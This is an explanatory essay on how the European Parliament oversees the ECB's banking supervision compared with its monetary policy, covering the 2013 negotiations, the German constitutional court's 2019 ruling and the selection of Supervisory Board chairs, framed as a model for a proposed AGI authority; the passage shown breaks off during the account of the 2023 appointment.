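# Accountability of ECB Banking Supervision to the European Parliament, and Whether Its Two-Track Model Fits an AGI Authority

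## The ECB's two jobs and the bodies that oversee it

The European Central Bank (ECB) is the central bank of the 21 European Union countries that use the euro. It has run monetary policy for the euro area since 1999 and has also supervised the area's largest banks since 4 November 2014. It supervises banks together with national supervisors through the Single Supervisory Mechanism (SSM). The European Parliament oversees the ECB in both jobs, but under different rules. In banking supervision, Parliament can veto the appointment of the person in charge, receives a record of internal meetings and can ask for confidential talks. It has no such rights over monetary policy. Two-track accountability means that one institution answers for two of its functions under different rules and to different depths.

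The ECB's case is relevant to the design of an AGI authority, a proposed international public body with power over artificial general intelligence, meaning AI able to do most intellectual work. If such a body both policed the developers of advanced AI and built or ran such AI itself, its overseers would have to decide whether one set of rules could cover two very different functions.

### Setting interest rates and supervising banks

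Monetary policy is how a central bank manages the cost and supply of money to keep prices stable. The ECB aims for 2% inflation over the medium term, and its main lever is the interest rates at which banks deposit money with it and borrow from it. When the ECB raises those rates, banks charge more for loans, households and companies borrow and spend less, and prices rise more slowly. When inflation surged after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, the ECB raised its key rates by as much as 450 basis points (4.5 percentage points), as it told Parliament in its *Feedback on the input provided by the European Parliament* (2024). Such a decision affects every borrower and saver in the euro area and is not addressed to any one of them. The ECB explains it at a press conference after the meeting.

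Banking supervision means checking that individual banks are sound and making them fix what is wrong. A bank lends out most of the money its depositors could ask to have back. When loans go bad, the loss falls first on the bank's capital, the money its owners have put or left in the business, so supervisors spend much of their effort checking that banks have enough of it. The ECB's supervisory powers come from the SSM Regulation of 2013, whose text is in the ECB's *Legal Framework for Banking Supervision* (2026). The ECB can grant and withdraw banking licences, order a bank to hold more capital than the legal minimum, stop it paying dividends, make it give up risky business and remove unfit members of its management. For breaches of directly applicable EU law, it can impose fines of up to twice the profit from the breach or up to 10% of annual turnover.

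These decisions concern individual firms. On 11 June 2026, for example, the ECB took CREDITAS B.V. under its direct supervision (*Changes to the list of significant supervised entities from last update*, 2026). The company had bought controlling stakes in MDB Group Limited, a Maltese group, and in two MeDirect banks, which made it the parent of a group that the ECB already supervised. Much of what a supervisor learns about a bank in this work is confidential by law. The duty of professional secrecy forbids the ECB's supervisory staff to disclose it, even after they leave their posts.

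### How the crisis moved supervision to the ECB

Before 2014 each country supervised its own banks. The financial crisis of 2008-2009 exposed the weakness of that arrangement inside a currency union. Governments rescued failing banks with public money, and some of those governments then needed rescuing by other European countries. Akbik's *Overseeing the European Central Bank in Banking Supervision* describes the result as a vicious circle between banks and states. The preamble of the SSM Regulation similarly describes how doubts about public debt, growth and the health of banks reinforced one another. It also concludes that coordination among national supervisors had not been enough.

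On 29 June 2012 the leaders of the euro countries agreed that, once an effective single supervisor involving the ECB existed, the European Stability Mechanism (their joint rescue fund) could put capital directly into troubled banks. A government would then no longer have to take the whole cost of a bank rescue onto its own books. The countries paying into the fund wanted a common supervisor first because they would be sharing losses that national supervisors had failed to prevent. The supervisor was set up, but Akbik notes that the direct recapitalisation of banks never happened.

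Governments chose the ECB partly because Article 127(6) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU) already let the Council give it specific supervisory tasks, so they didn't need to negotiate a new treaty. The ECB also had expertise in financial stability, and many national central banks already supervised banks. Critics worried that supervision would conflict with monetary policy, because a central bank that knows how fragile its banks are might hesitate to raise interest rates.

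The Council adopted the SSM Regulation on 15 October 2013 under a special procedure in which Parliament had only a right to be consulted. Akbik points out that this gave Parliament the same formal standing as the ECB, which also issued an opinion. But on 6 November 2013, Parliament's president, Martin Schulz, and the ECB's president, Mario Draghi, signed the *Interinstitutional Agreement between the European Parliament and the European Central Bank*, which sets out how Parliament oversees the ECB's supervisory work.

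When ECB banking supervision began in November 2014, the ECB took direct charge of 120 banking groups with 82% of the euro area banking sector's assets. By 1 September 2026 it was supervising 109, with total assets of about €29.5 trillion in the second quarter. Their market share has hardly changed. Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, puts it at nearly 82% of banking assets in the participating countries. The Council of the EU's *Single Supervisory Mechanism* page gives almost 85%, alongside an older count of around 120 banks. Takeovers account for much of the decline in the number of banks. In 2025, for example, BPER Banca bought Banca Popolare di Sondrio, and Monte dei Paschi di Siena bought Mediobanca.

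The ECB directly supervises "significant" banks. A bank is significant if its assets exceed €30 billion or if it is large relative to its home economy, among other criteria. MDB Group qualified because its assets exceeded both €5 billion and 20% of Malta's GDP. National supervisors oversee the smaller banks, 2,139 of them according to the ECB's *Significance Assessment* (2025), while the ECB remains responsible for the system as a whole.

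### Who drafts a decision and who adopts it

The Governing Council is the ECB's highest decision-making body. It consists of the six members of the Executive Board, who run the bank day to day under its President, and the governors of the euro area's national central banks. It sets interest rates and formally adopts supervisory decisions.

The Supervisory Board does the supervisory work that leads up to those decisions. Its Chair, currently Claudia Buch, works full time and may not sit on the Governing Council. Its Vice-Chair comes from the Executive Board. The other members are four ECB representatives and one representative of the national supervisor in each participating country. Each member has one vote, a simple majority usually decides, and the Chair breaks ties.

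Decisions about banks typically follow the non-objection procedure. The Supervisory Board writes a complete draft and sends it to the Governing Council and, at the same time, to the national supervisors of the countries concerned. The draft takes effect unless the Governing Council objects within a fixed period of at most ten working days, or 48 hours in an emergency. If the Governing Council objects, it must give its reasons in writing, in particular any monetary policy concerns.

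New banking licences follow a similar procedure but start with the national supervisor, which drafts the approval. The approval stands unless the ECB objects within ten working days, a period it can extend once. Some routine matters no longer reach the ECB's top level. RegAlert's *Decision (EU) 2026/564 of the European Central Bank on delegation of powers* (2026) summarises a February 2026 decision that lets heads of work units approve mergers, divisions and acquisitions with limited effects on a bank's capital, liquidity and governance. They cannot refuse these transactions or decide complex or sensitive cases.

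Parliament has no role in this sequence and does not see draft decisions about banks before they are adopted. However, the Interinstitutional Agreement entitles Parliament's committee to receive drafts of general rules on which the ECB must consult the public before the consultation opens. If the Governing Council blocks a Supervisory Board draft, the ECB President must tell the committee's chair why, within the limits of confidentiality.

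The committee in question is the Committee on Economic and Monetary Affairs (ECON), which questions the ECB on both its jobs and does most of Parliament's work on them. Governments have their own channels, and the names are easy to confuse:

- The Council of the EU, usually just "the Council", brings together ministers from the member states. It passed the SSM Regulation and appoints the Chair of the Supervisory Board, with only the participating countries' votes counting.
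- The Eurogroup is the meeting of the euro countries' finance ministers. It can call in the Chair and put questions to the ECB about supervision.
- The European Council consists of the heads of state or government. It chooses the members of the ECB's Executive Board.

National parliaments can also write to the ECB about supervision and invite the Chair or another Supervisory Board member to discuss their own country's banks. According to the ECB's *Accountability* page, the European Court of Auditors, the EU's external auditor, may examine how efficiently the ECB manages its supervisory work. Outsiders can follow the European Parliament's oversight most easily, because its hearings and letters are public, while the ECB's exchanges with the Eurogroup stay confidential.

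### What it means to hold the ECB to account

Accountability here means that an overseer can get information about what an institution has done, demand reasons, and impose consequences if the reasons are not good enough. ECON gets information when it reads a record of a Supervisory Board meeting. A Member of the European Parliament (MEP) demands reasons by asking the President at a hearing why rates went up. Refusing to confirm a candidate for Chair is a consequence.

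*The ECB's accountability to the European Parliament 2019-2024* (Dreher, Hernborg and colleagues, 2024), an article in the ECB's *Economic Bulletin*, describes central bank accountability as a combination of transparency, explanation and justification towards elected representatives. This description covers information and reasons but leaves out consequences. The omission is understandable because EU treaties protect the ECB's independence, but it makes a large practical difference. An institution can publish a great deal and answer every question while its overseer remains unable to change anything. Parliament passes yearly resolutions on the ECB's monetary policy and banking supervision, but these are not binding.

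Parliament also cannot give orders in either field. The SSM Regulation forbids members of the Supervisory Board to seek or take instructions from EU institutions or national governments. The consequences Parliament can impose therefore come mostly through appointments, removals and the banking laws it writes with the Council, and do not apply to individual decisions.

### The Treaty baseline for monetary policy

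The ECB's monetary policy role is based on independence. Article 130 TFEU bars the ECB from seeking or taking instructions from EU institutions, national governments or any other body. Article 282(3) makes it independent in using its powers and managing its finances, and requires EU institutions and governments to respect that independence. This protection is unusually hard to undo. A national parliament can generally rewrite its central bank's mandate by majority vote, but changing the ECB's mandate, as Akbik notes, requires a treaty change and so the agreement of every member state.

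Against this, the Treaty sets fairly limited duties. Article 284(3) requires the ECB to send an annual report to Parliament and other institutions, and to present it to Parliament. Parliament's committee may also hear the President or another Executive Board member, at Parliament's request or on the ECB's own initiative. The President's quarterly hearings before ECON, known as the Monetary Dialogue, grew out of that clause, but the Treaty does not specify how many hearings there should be.

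Under Article 283(2), the European Council appoints the ECB's Executive Board members after consulting Parliament, which cannot veto its choice. In September 2023, the European Council consulted Parliament on Piero Cipollone, its candidate for an eight-year term, and ECON assessed his credentials (European Parliament, 2023). Parliament also has no part in removing members. Only the EU's Court of Justice can compulsorily retire an Executive Board member, on an application from the Governing Council or the Executive Board.

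The rest developed as practice. MEPs have long sent the President written questions, and ECON members visit the ECB every year. In June 2023 the two institutions formalised these practices in an exchange of letters, which the European Parliament approved by 614 votes to 15, with 5 abstentions. In the letters, the two sides "envisage" at least four hearings a year and "endeavour" to keep up the written answers, which is softer wording than the repeated "shall" of the Interinstitutional Agreement on supervision. The letters did not address a long-standing complaint about access to the Governing Council's minutes. Parltrack, a website that follows Parliament's procedures, lists an amendment to the approving resolution regretting that MEPs had still not obtained access to them. The Governing Council's proceedings are confidential under the ECB's Statute, although the ECB publishes its own accounts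 of the monetary policy meetings.

The supervision rules in the table come from the SSM Regulation and the Interinstitutional Agreement. The monetary policy rules come from the Treaty, the Statute and the practice that the 2023 letters describe.

| | Monetary policy | Banking supervision |
|---|---|---|
| Appointment | European Council appoints after consulting Parliament | Parliament can veto the ECB's candidates for Chair and Vice-Chair |
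| Removal | Court of Justice, at the ECB's request | Council, on an ECB proposal that Parliament has approved |
| Hearings | President, at least four a year | Chair, two a year plus the annual report |
| Letters | Written answers by agreed practice | Written answers within five weeks |
| Records | Published accounts of meetings, but no access to minutes | Record of Supervisory Board proceedings for ECON |
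| Confidential meetings | No formal right, occasional closed sessions | Chair meets ECON's leaders on a reasoned request |
| Inquiries | General Treaty power, no agreed procedure | General Treaty power plus an agreed duty to cooperate |

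## Why banking supervision came with stronger parliamentary oversight than monetary policy

Danièle Nouy, the first Chair of the Supervisory Board, told MEPs in 2014 that the accountability rules for ECB supervision were perhaps among the most far-reaching for any independent central bank that supervises banks. Akbik quotes the remark in *Overseeing the European Central Bank in Banking Supervision*. By then the ECB had set interest rates for fifteen years under much less extensive accountability rules.

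There are four usual explanations for the stronger oversight. Supervising banks may be a different kind of work that needs closer scrutiny. National parliaments may have needed compensation for powers that left their countries. The law may have left room for new rules on supervision but not on interest rates. Or the European Parliament may have won its rights by bargaining, because in 2013 it could block a law that governments wanted. More than one of these can be true, but anyone who wants to copy the model should care which of them explain the stronger oversight. The same rights should suit other bodies with the same task if they follow from the nature of that task, but rights won by bargaining depend on who holds a veto when governments set up the body.

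### Why politicians do not set interest rates

Lower interest rates raise spending and employment fairly quickly, but the inflation that follows takes longer to appear. A government facing an election therefore has a reason to want low rates now and leave the higher prices to its successor. If workers and firms expect this inflation, they ask for higher wages and set higher prices in advance, and the country gets the inflation without the extra jobs. Economists call this problem time inconsistency, because a government may sincerely promise low inflation and later have an incentive to break that promise. A government makes the promise easier to believe by handing decisions on interest rates to officials it can neither instruct nor dismiss.

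Fromage and Ibrido (2018), in *The ‘Banking Dialogue’ as a model to improve parliamentary involvement*, explain that central bank independence helps to keep inflation low because politicians seeking re-election favour policies with immediate effects over longer-term ones. The other traditional argument for independence is expertise. Goldmann, in *The Case for Intra-executive Accountability in the Banking Union*, adds that the argument works only if the question is largely technical, so that unelected officials do not end up deciding on a large scale who gains and who loses. Defenders of independence often leave this condition unstated.

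The case for the ECB's independence doesn't rule out questions from MEPs, because those questions have no immediate binding consequences for the bank. Giving MEPs better information would therefore reduce its independence only slightly. But Fromage and Ibrido accept that the ECB has grounds for leaving speakers' names out of its published accounts of monetary policy meetings, since naming them could unsettle markets. Still, the case for independence mainly explains why MEPs can't overrule a rate decision, and does much less to explain why they have so few rights to information about one.

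### What is different about supervising banks

Supervisors need protection from politicians too, but for a different reason. A minister may want them to go easy on a bank that employs many voters or buys the government's bonds, and the bank will want the same. The preamble of the SSM Regulation justifies independence by the need to prevent undue political influence and industry interference. Amtenbrink and Markakis point out in *Towards a meaningful prudential supervision dialogue in the Euro area* that the ban on taking instructions is nearly identical for supervision and monetary policy.

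Unlike monetary policy, banking supervision directly affects the property rights of named firms, through fines and licence withdrawals. Supervisors also have no single numerical target. Amtenbrink and Markakis find that the SSM Regulation sets several broad objectives in no clear order, chiefly the soundness of banks and the stability of the financial system in the Union and in each member state. These can conflict, since stability in the Union may require supervisors to let a bank fail at great cost to its home country. Even a bank's failure doesn't clearly show whether supervisors did their job well, because they may have missed something or rightly declined to prop it up.

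Attempts to define a clearer yardstick for supervision have not helped much. The ECB has defined financial stability as a state in which systemic risk does not build up, and systemic risk as the risk of disruption severe enough that growth and welfare "may be materially affected". Amtenbrink and Markakis object that this replaces one vague yardstick with another. They also cite the European Court of Auditors, which found that the ECB had no formal framework for showing whether the SSM met its objectives. The ECB tracked its supervisory work on an internal dashboard, but only the Supervisory Board and senior managers could see it. By contrast, anyone can compare inflation with the 2% aim in monetary policy, which the ECB chose itself because the Treaty requires price stability without defining it.

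Banking supervision has no numerical target, which makes closer parliamentary oversight more desirable but also less effective. MEPs can't judge a supervisor by results alone, so they have a reason to want more information. However, Amtenbrink and Markakis treat a clear yardstick as a precondition of accountability. They warn that without one, hearings can turn into a general exchange of information or, at worst, a settling of political scores.

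Scholars disagree about whether monetary policy or banking supervision has the clearer aims. Fromage and Ibrido think the monetary mandate is vaguer and that MEPs can trace the supervisor's tasks more easily. Amtenbrink and Markakis note that view but take the opposite one, though they also say the basic case for accountability is much the same for both.

A decision about one bank also affects some countries more than others. Fromage and Ibrido suggest this could be why national parliaments have a formal role in supervision and none in monetary policy. This uneven effect explains less about the European Parliament's role. Courts can review a decision against a named firm, and a bank that loses its licence can go first to the ECB's Administrative Board of Review and then to the EU's Court of Justice. Goldmann argues that courts handle routine administrative decisions well, while parliamentary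 control is too general to cover individual ones.

He sees a stronger case for political oversight where supervisors have wide discretion. When a bank is in trouble, the ECB judges whether it is failing, and the Single Resolution Board, the EU agency that winds up large banks, acts on that judgment. The law allows the ECB to declare a failure early, which may save money, or later, which may give other exposed banks time to prepare. Such decisions are political in a way that approving a bank's new director is not, although the same oversight rules cover both.

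### The objection from bond buying

If supervision needs closer oversight because supervisors have wide discretion and their decisions create winners and losers, then so does modern monetary policy. In March 2015 the ECB began buying government bonds on a large scale through its Public Sector Purchase Programme. Such purchases raise bond prices and lower long-term interest rates. Governments with large debts gain, as do people who own shares or houses, while savers who rely on interest lose. Goldmann writes that bond buying increased the ECB's discretion, or rather revealed discretion it already had.

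In May 2020 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court ruled that the ECB's decisions on its Public Sector Purchase Programme exceeded EU competences. The judges held that the ECB had not shown that it weighed the programme's monetary aim against its economic side effects. The line between monetary and fiscal policy had begun to blur before the supervision rules were drafted. Fromage and Ibrido recall that the ECB bought Italian government bonds in 2011, and that another scholar asked whether the ECB's President should have appeared before the Italian parliament.

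Defenders of the monetary track reply that MEPs can still check inflation against 2%, however the ECB pursues it. They also argue that the ECB bought bonds broadly in proportion to each country's share of its capital, so it was not picking out individual firms or governments as a supervisor must. A government with large debts also has more reason to want low rates, which makes the time-inconsistency problem worse and independence more valuable. Goldmann still thinks that expertise and time inconsistency favour a degree of autonomy, and he notes that nobody has proposed breaking up the ECB and giving its powers to the European Commission, the EU's executive.

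These are good reasons to keep politicians from deciding on bond purchases, but they justify independence, not weaker oversight. They do not explain why MEPs should receive a record of the Supervisory Board's meetings but not of the Governing Council's. The inflation figure is also a poor guide to side effects, because the ECB could hit 2% exactly and still shift a great deal of wealth. Fromage and Ibrido conclude that the supervision rules could serve as a model for reforming the monetary ones, and the 2023 exchange of letters has since moved the monetary track slightly in that direction.

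### Making up for lost national control

The lawmakers gave their reason in the preamble of the SSM Regulation, which says that appropriate accountability requirements should balance the transfer of supervisory powers to the Union. The effect of the transfer varied by country, and in Germany it was large. *Leitsätze zum Urteil des Zweiten Senats vom 30. Juli 2019* (2019), the banking union judgment of the Bundesverfassungsgericht, Germany's constitutional court, describes the old arrangement. BaFin, the German financial supervisor, took the formal measures against banks, usually relying on findings by the Bundesbank, the German central bank. The finance ministry supervised both the legality and the substance of BaFin's work. A member of the Bundestag, Germany's parliament, could therefore press the minister about a bank, and the minister could act.

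Under the SSM Regulation, BaFin too must work without ministerial instructions when it carries out SSM tasks, even for the smaller banks it still supervises. By contrast, the Bundestag had little control over interest rates to lose, because the Bundesbank had set them independently of the government for decades before 1999. This is the best argument for treating the two transfers differently, though it is weaker for countries where an independent central bank already supervised the banks.

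National parliaments lost influence, but the stronger rights that compensated for this loss went largely to the European Parliament. According to Fromage and Ibrido, the French politicians Jacques Chirac and Valéry Giscard d'Estaing had proposed a larger role for national parliaments and an interparliamentary committee during the earlier debates on monetary union. The European Parliament rejected both ideas, perhaps to protect its own new rights.

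### The German court's answer in 2019

In the Federal Constitutional Court, six complainants, most of them professors, challenged German participation in the banking union. They argued that the EU had exceeded its powers and that the arrangement violated the "right to democracy" that the court derives from the German constitution. The court had to decide whether reporting duties and hearings could make up for the lost chain of control, and it dismissed the complaints on 30 July 2019.

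Germany's Constitutional Court starts from the principle that public authority must come from the people, usually through a parliament and a minister who can give officials orders. An independent body doesn't take such orders, so the court allows one only within limits, with a justification and compensating measures. The constitution expressly permits Germany to transfer central banking to an independent ECB, but the judges read that permission narrowly and refused to extend it to other fields. They held that if the ECB receives tasks beyond monetary policy, lawmakers must add safeguards that keep the loss of democratic control to what is strictly necessary. This reasoning supports stronger oversight of supervision even if supervision and monetary policy are equally political, because supervision was an extra power for a body that already had a monetary mandate the judges called far-reaching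 and hard to contain.

The court then looked at the safeguards. The ECB's decision-makers take office through regulated appointments and must follow EU law, including fundamental rights and proportionality. Banks can challenge decisions before the Administrative Board of Review, which gives its opinion within two months, and before the Court of Justice. The ECB reports to the EU institutions and to national parliaments. In its English press release, *If interpreted strictly, the framework for the European Banking Union* (2019), the court called the reduced democratic legitimation "a cause for concern" but "still acceptable" because these safeguards compensate for it.

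The full judgment gives reporting duties less weight than that summary suggests. The Bundesverfassungsgericht wrote that duties to report and explain do not offset the lost influence, but that they let politicians assess the ECB's conduct, take it to court if it breaks the law, and change or even abolish the SSM if it works badly. In that sense, the judges held, the EU legislature keeps the final say on banking supervision. They also insisted that the ECB must comply when national parliaments use their rights, since otherwise the Bundestag could no longer answer to voters for supervision.

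So accountability rules passed the test only together with courts and a legislature able to change the law, and the legislature's power to do so is limited. Under Article 127(6), the Council would have to amend the ECB's supervisory tasks unanimously, so one government could block a change, and the Council would only have to consult Parliament.

Other lawyers have criticised the judgment. Häde (2019), who had represented the German government in the case, thought in *Das Urteil des Bundesverfassungsgerichts zur Bankenunion* that the judges had read EU law more narrowly than the Court of Justice very probably would have. Goldmann argues that the German court treats independent institutions as a defect in democracy, whereas the EU owes much of what it has achieved to them. He concludes that Parliament, the courts, and reviews by the Commission and the Court of Auditors together leave no severe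 accountability gap in supervision. A ruling from 2019 can't show what negotiators had in mind in 2013, so the evidence for that has to come from the record of the time.

### What the treaties left open

Governments could add binding accountability rules more easily for banking supervision than for monetary policy, because the supervisory rules are in the SSM Regulation and the monetary ones are in the Treaty. Changing the Treaty requires the agreement of every member state, as adopting the Regulation did, so unanimity, often given as the legal difference, does not distinguish them. But a Treaty change also needs ratification in every country, in some cases by referendum, while the Regulation needed only a vote in the Council. Governments were also writing the Regulation from scratch, so they could add a new accountability rule by adding an article. To strengthen the monetary rules in the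 same binding way, they would have had to reopen a settlement in force since the 1990s.

The member states were aware of how little room the Treaty gave them. According to the Council of the European Union's *Bank supervision* (2013), they said at an informal meeting in Dublin on 12 April 2013 that they were ready to work constructively on a proposal for treaty change and to adjust the Regulation if Article 127(6) changed. The Treaty also bans instructions to the ECB, and the German court held that this ban covers the ECB's supervisory tasks, though other lawyers have debated this. On the court's reading, no accountability rule could have given MEPs the power to direct a supervisory decision.

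The law therefore explains why there was an opening in supervision. Governments could have used that opening to write only a duty to report.

### The negotiations of 2013

The Commission had proposed the SSM Regulation in September 2012 together with a law amending the rules of the European Banking Authority (EBA). The EBA is an EU agency that drafts common technical standards for banks in all member states, including those outside the euro. The amendment changed how the EBA's board votes so that SSM countries could not dominate it.

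The Council could ignore Parliament's opinion on the SSM Regulation, but it needed Parliament's agreement to the EBA amendment. It planned to adopt the two together and would have struggled to separate them, because countries outside the euro could veto the SSM Regulation and were unlikely to let it pass without the protection that the EBA amendment gave them. Parliament could thus hold up the SSM Regulation by withholding its agreement to the EBA amendment. Political scientists call this arena-linking, and they list delay as a companion tactic. A parliament can often wait longer than governments, which voters tend to blame when European policy goes wrong.

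Some MEPs did not want to wait. In an early committee debate, reported in Agence Europe's *MEPs try to slow down banking union process*, the German Green Sven Giegold said that Parliament was stronger against the Council when it moved fast and together. The Portuguese Socialist Elisa Ferreira did not want anyone to use Parliament as a pretext for delays.

Negotiators from Parliament, the Council and the Commission reached a deal on 19 March 2013 that left the details of Parliament's oversight to a separate agreement with the ECB. *Landmark banking supervision deal includes key provisions on democratic accountability* (2013), a statement from Giegold's political group, Greens/EFA, made Parliament's final approval conditional on that agreement. Giegold was steering the EBA amendment through Parliament, and the Belgian Christian Democrat Marianne Thyssen was steering the SSM Regulation.

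On 22 May Parliament approved the content of both laws but put off the final vote, which kept up the pressure for an agreement on parliamentary scrutiny. Greens/EFA's *Landmark banking supervision rules approved; final go-ahead pending agreement on EP scrutiny* (2013) quotes Giegold calling for "much more constructive engagement" from the ECB.

Talks continued through the summer, and on 9 July Thyssen, Giegold and Sharon Bowles, the British Liberal who chaired ECON, met the ECB's Vice-President, Vítor Constâncio. According to Agence Europe's *ECB and EP negotiate supervision cooperation agreement* (2013), three matters were still open: how much extra information the ECB would provide, whether MEPs could see confidential material before a formal investigation began, and how the Chair and Vice-Chair would be selected. A source in Parliament told the agency that German MEPs had to show voters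 at home that the transfer of powers came with new democratic controls. The source also said the ECB was reluctant to promise much, citing its independence in monetary policy. The agency noted that Parliament would lose its leverage once it voted.

Parliament was due to hold its final vote on Tuesday 10 September. The negotiators had asked its president, Schulz, to settle the remaining points directly with Draghi, and the two held five rounds of talks in about a week. In a discussion paper obtained by Reuters, the ECB resisted Parliament's demand for detailed minutes of supervisory meetings and offered "summaries" instead, fearing that sensitive information would leak. Gulf Times' *EU parliament threatens to delay ECB bank supervision*, a Reuters story, reported that Draghi had cancelled a trip to Strasbourg, where Parliament was sitting, while he looked for a compromise. MEPs postponed the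 vote until Thursday to raise the pressure. Central Banking's *ECB reaches agreement with European Parliament over SSM minutes* also linked the delay to the appointment of the Chair and Vice-Chair.

Parliament and the ECB reached a deal that Tuesday evening. Agence Europe's *EP-ECB cooperation and information exchange agreement* (2013) quotes a spokesman for the Liberal group as saying the ECB had accepted Parliament's demand for a "comprehensive and meaningful record of proceedings". Before the vote on Thursday 12 September, Schulz read out a joint declaration in which he and Draghi backed the draft agreement and called on their institutions to adopt it quickly. He explained that they would sign the declaration as soon as MEPs had passed the two laws, according to the verbatim record, the European Parliament's *Az Európai Bankhatóság és a hitelintézetek prudenciális felügyelete* (2013).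 The European Parliament's *Prudential supervision of credit institutions* (2013) records that MEPs approved the SSM Regulation by 559 votes to 62, with 18 abstentions.

Parliament gave up its leverage that day in return for a public promise, since the agreement was still a draft. The promise was kept in November, when the two presidents signed the Interinstitutional Agreement after the Council had adopted the laws. The agreement took effect the next day and appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 30 November.

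### Which explanations the record supports

Bargaining is the explanation with the most direct evidence. The ECB went from offering summaries to accepting a comprehensive record within days, while Parliament was withholding its vote. This evidence warrants some caution because much of the testimony comes from MEPs and parliamentary officials who had reason to present the result as their victory. The ECB also gained a promise of safeguards for confidential information in the joint declaration. But a comparison with the Maastricht Treaty, which created the monetary rules, also supports the bargaining explanation. Fromage and Ibrido recount that in 1990 Parliament asked for the ECB President to appear before its committee twice a year and whenever important circumstances required it. The governments did not write this into the Treaty, and Parliament had no linked law that it could withhold as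 leverage.

Bargaining explains only part of this oversight. The Council of the European Union said the March deal "strengthens accountability" and gives Parliament a "greater role" in appointments, which implies that governments had accepted some oversight before MEPs pushed for more. The wish to compensate for lost national control could explain why they accepted it, and it also helps to explain why German MEPs pushed so hard.

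The nature of supervision had the least influence on how strong Parliament's rights would be, though it made the deal easier to accept. The Liberal leader Guy Verhofstadt welcomed the agreement partly because it left the ECB's monetary credibility intact. Yet in July the ECB had reportedly cited its monetary independence as an argument against disclosure in supervision, as if both tasks required the same secrecy. The difference between the tasks did affect the form of the rights. Because supervisors hold confidential information about individual firms, MEPs got confidential talks with the Chair and a written record of meetings that the public cannot attend.

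## Choosing and removing the person in charge

Parliament gained a veto over the Chair and Vice-Chair of the Supervisory Board in the 2013 talks. The strength of that veto depends largely on who writes the candidate list and what happens after a refusal.

### From the vacancy notice to the Council's decision

Under Article 26 of the SSM Regulation, the ECB proposes a candidate for Chair after hearing the Supervisory Board. Parliament approves or rejects the candidate, and the Council of the EU then makes the appointment by qualified majority, a vote that takes account of countries' populations. The Chair must have recognised standing and experience in banking and finance. The term lasts five years and cannot be renewed.

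The agreement between the European Parliament and ECB adds a timetable:

1. The ECB tells ECON the selection criteria and the job profile two weeks before it publishes the vacancy notice.
2. It describes the pool of applicants to ECON (how many applied, their mix of skills, gender and nationality) and explains how it screens them. ECON has no right to the applicants' names at this stage.
3. It sends ECON a shortlist of at least two candidates, at least three weeks before it proposes one of them.
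4. ECON has a week to ask questions about the criteria and the shortlist. The ECB has two weeks to answer in writing.
5. The ECB proposes one candidate and gives its reasons in writing.
6. ECON questions the candidate in a public hearing and votes, and then the full Parliament votes. Parliament normally aims to finish within six weeks of the proposal.
7. If Parliament approves, the Council decides. If Parliament refuses, the ECB may pick someone else from the original applicants or start again with a new vacancy notice.

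If ECON takes its full week to ask questions and the ECB takes its full two weeks to answer them, the answers arrive on the first day the ECB may announce its choice. ECON can only ask questions at this stage. The ECB does not have to find out which candidate MEPs prefer, or nominate the runner-up if Parliament rejects its first choice.

### Who draws up the list

Under the ECB's *Vacancy notice Chair of the Supervisory Board* (2023), the Governing Council sets up a pre-selection panel, which compares the applications and interviews the strongest candidates. In 2023 the consultancy Deloitte also assessed their leadership skills. The panel sends a shortlist and a report to the Governing Council, and Parliament sees the names once the Governing Council has endorsed them. The ECB adopted its shortlist on 5 July 2023, twelve days after applications closed.

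The ECB also writes the criteria. The Interinstitutional Agreement lists experience in "financial supervision and macro-prudential oversight" among them. Macroprudential oversight means guarding the financial system as a whole rather than checking individual banks. The ECB's 2023 vacancy notice required considerable experience in only one of the two fields. That suited a candidate who had worked mainly on financial stability, and MEPs later complained about the limited supervisory experience of the ECB's nominee.

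### The first two Chairs

Danièle Nouy took office on 1 January 2014, less than eight weeks after the agreement came into force. The advance notice to ECON and the three weeks with the shortlist would have taken five of those weeks, so the first selection is very unlikely to have followed the full timetable.

Andrea Enria's appointment in 2018 went smoothly. He was running the European Banking Authority, so MEPs already knew his work. ECON approved him on 20 November by 42 votes to 1, with 9 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *Green light from MEPs for appointment of Mr Enria*. The Council appointed him on 6 December, as the legal database Lexaris records, and he started on 1 January 2019.

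### Buch or Delgado

The 2023 shortlist consisted of two women, Claudia Buch and Margarita Delgado, who were deputy heads of Germany's Bundesbank and the Bank of Spain. Parliament preferred Delgado because she had more experience as a supervisor, according to *ECB's supervisor pick gets Brussels' backing after tough hearing* (Canepa and Koranyi, Reuters, 2023).

MEPs had formed that view in July, when ECON's coordinators, who lead the political groups on the committee, heard both candidates behind closed doors. Two people at the hearings told Canepa and Koranyi that Delgado had impressed MEPs with her detailed knowledge of banking and supervision. They said Buch had also made a good impression, though one said she went into less detail. These sources said the coordinators took no vote, but Agence Europe's *European Parliament supports appointment of Claudia Buch* (2023) reported that they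 had informally voted for Delgado. When the ECB (2023) announced Buch's nomination on 13 September, it confirmed that the Governing Council had received the coordinators' views. It said a majority had backed Buch in a secret ballot but gave no reason for departing from those views.

Buch appeared before ECON a week later. Most of the MEPs who spoke criticised the ECB for disregarding their opinion. Marco Zanni, from the right-wing Identity and Democracy group, asked about her limited experience as a bank supervisor. Reuters' *Germany's Buch picked for top ECB supervision role* reported that she had represented Germany on the Supervisory Board only since March. Buch replied that she had spent ten years in charge of financial stability at the Bundesbank and worked closely with supervisors there.

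Jonás Fernández, a Spanish Socialist, objected that Buch was ineligible because the Regulation bars members of the Governing Council from becoming Chair, and she was the alternate who stood in for the Bundesbank's president there. The ECB answered in a legal opinion that an alternate is not a member. Buch promised to resign as alternate if appointed, but if Fernández was right, this would not have made her eligible, because the vacancy notice required applicants to meet the criteria on the closing date. The ECB's reading fits the Regulation's wording better, but Fernández had a point about its purpose if the rule exists to keep people close to interest rate decisions from moving straight into supervision.

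ECON backed Buch that day by 29 votes to 23, with 2 abstentions. Three members changing sides would have produced a tie, so the support of the liberal Renew Europe group probably mattered. In *Vote on ECB's supervisory board*, Cuena Vilches (2023) explained on the group's behalf that it wanted to avoid an institutional crisis and that Buch had proved her competence at the hearing. Stéphanie Yon-Courtin, Renew's lead MEP on the committee, said a crisis would have helped only the Eurosceptics. She also said that the ECB had not respected Parliament's authority and that this should remain an exception.

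Some MEPs suspected a trade between governments. Agence Europe's *Claudia Buch says she has skills and experience* reported a view that choosing a German over a Spaniard would help Nadia Calviño, Spain's finance minister, become president of the European Investment Bank, the EU's public lender. The most outspoken critics of Buch's nomination, Fernández and the Green MEP Ernest Urtasun, are Spanish, as Delgado is, so national loyalty could explain their anger. But if the suspected trade was real, they were also arguing against Calviño's interests.

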